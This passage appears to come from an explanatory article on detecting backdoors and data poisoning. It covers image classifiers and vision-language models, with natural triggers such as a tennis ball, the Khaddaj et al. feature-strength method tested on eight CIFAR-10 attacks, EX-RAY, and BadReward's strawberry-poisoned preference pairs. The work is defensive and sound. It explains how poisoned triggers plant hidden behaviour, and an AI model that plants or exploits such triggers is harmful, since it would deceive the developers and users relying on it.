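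In the second example, adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet classifier, trained on clean data, choose the label "tennis ball", whatever else the picture showed. An attacker could exploit this link just as they would a planted backdoor. The birthday cake in CC3M is a similar case.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detection method relies on an assumption about the data or the attack, and fails when that assumption is wrong. Spectral signatures and local-density detection assume that poisoned samples are separated from clean ones in the embeddings. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned samples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones. A detector trained on the output of a known tool, as LightShed was on Nightshade images, assumes that the attacker alters images much as that tool does.

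Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let g(k) be how confidently a model, on average, gives pictures with a certain feature their training label when k other pictures with that feature are in the training data. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of adding one more such picture. One more photograph of a rare dog breed can improve a model's recognition of that breed considerably, while one more photograph with grass in it changes very little. A working backdoor must be strong at some point, because the model ignores the trigger when k is zero and obeys it once k is large enough. If some natural feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a detector would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

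Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these effects by training 100,000 small classifiers for each of the eight attacks, usually on random halves of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another's labels and usually removed the 10% of pictures that appeared most often in such groups. Removing these pictures raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger to at least 83% for every attack (see the table of eight attacks). Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

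The assumption failed at first in one of the eight experiments. Half of the poison was enough to have the full effect, so adding another poisoned picture changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers corrected this by training on 30% of the data instead of half. They discovered the problem by comparing their estimates with a list of the poisoned pictures, which a real defender would not have. Training 100,000 VLMs is also infeasible, so for preference data the method is more useful as a way of thinking about detection than as a tool.

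An earlier paper, *EX-RAY* (2021), is more hopeful about telling planted backdoors from natural ones. Its method takes a suspected trigger found in a trained model and compares the trigger's features with those that normally distinguish the two classes involved. The method treats the backdoor as natural if the two sets are similar, as when antlers lead a model to label an image as a deer, and as planted if they differ. The researchers report that this worked better than other ways of screening out natural backdoors, including on models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection.

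*EX-RAY* still has to assume that planted triggers have different features from natural ones, so it does not refute the later argument. It does show that such an assumption can hold often enough to be useful. The results on CC3M support the same practical reply. Huang and colleagues could not prove that a high-scoring picture was malicious, but removing such pictures stopped most of the attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly. They also did not need to decide whether someone had planted the cake pictures, since the dataset was better without them.

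A developer cannot easily discard unusual preference pairs without first deciding whether they are malicious. In the simpler version of BadReward, the chosen pictures visibly contain strawberries. A detector might find that strawberries strongly predict which picture is preferred when the prompt mentions fruit, but the pairs would look the same if the annotators liked strawberries. The developer needs a view on what the generator should draw for those prompts before calling the pattern poison.
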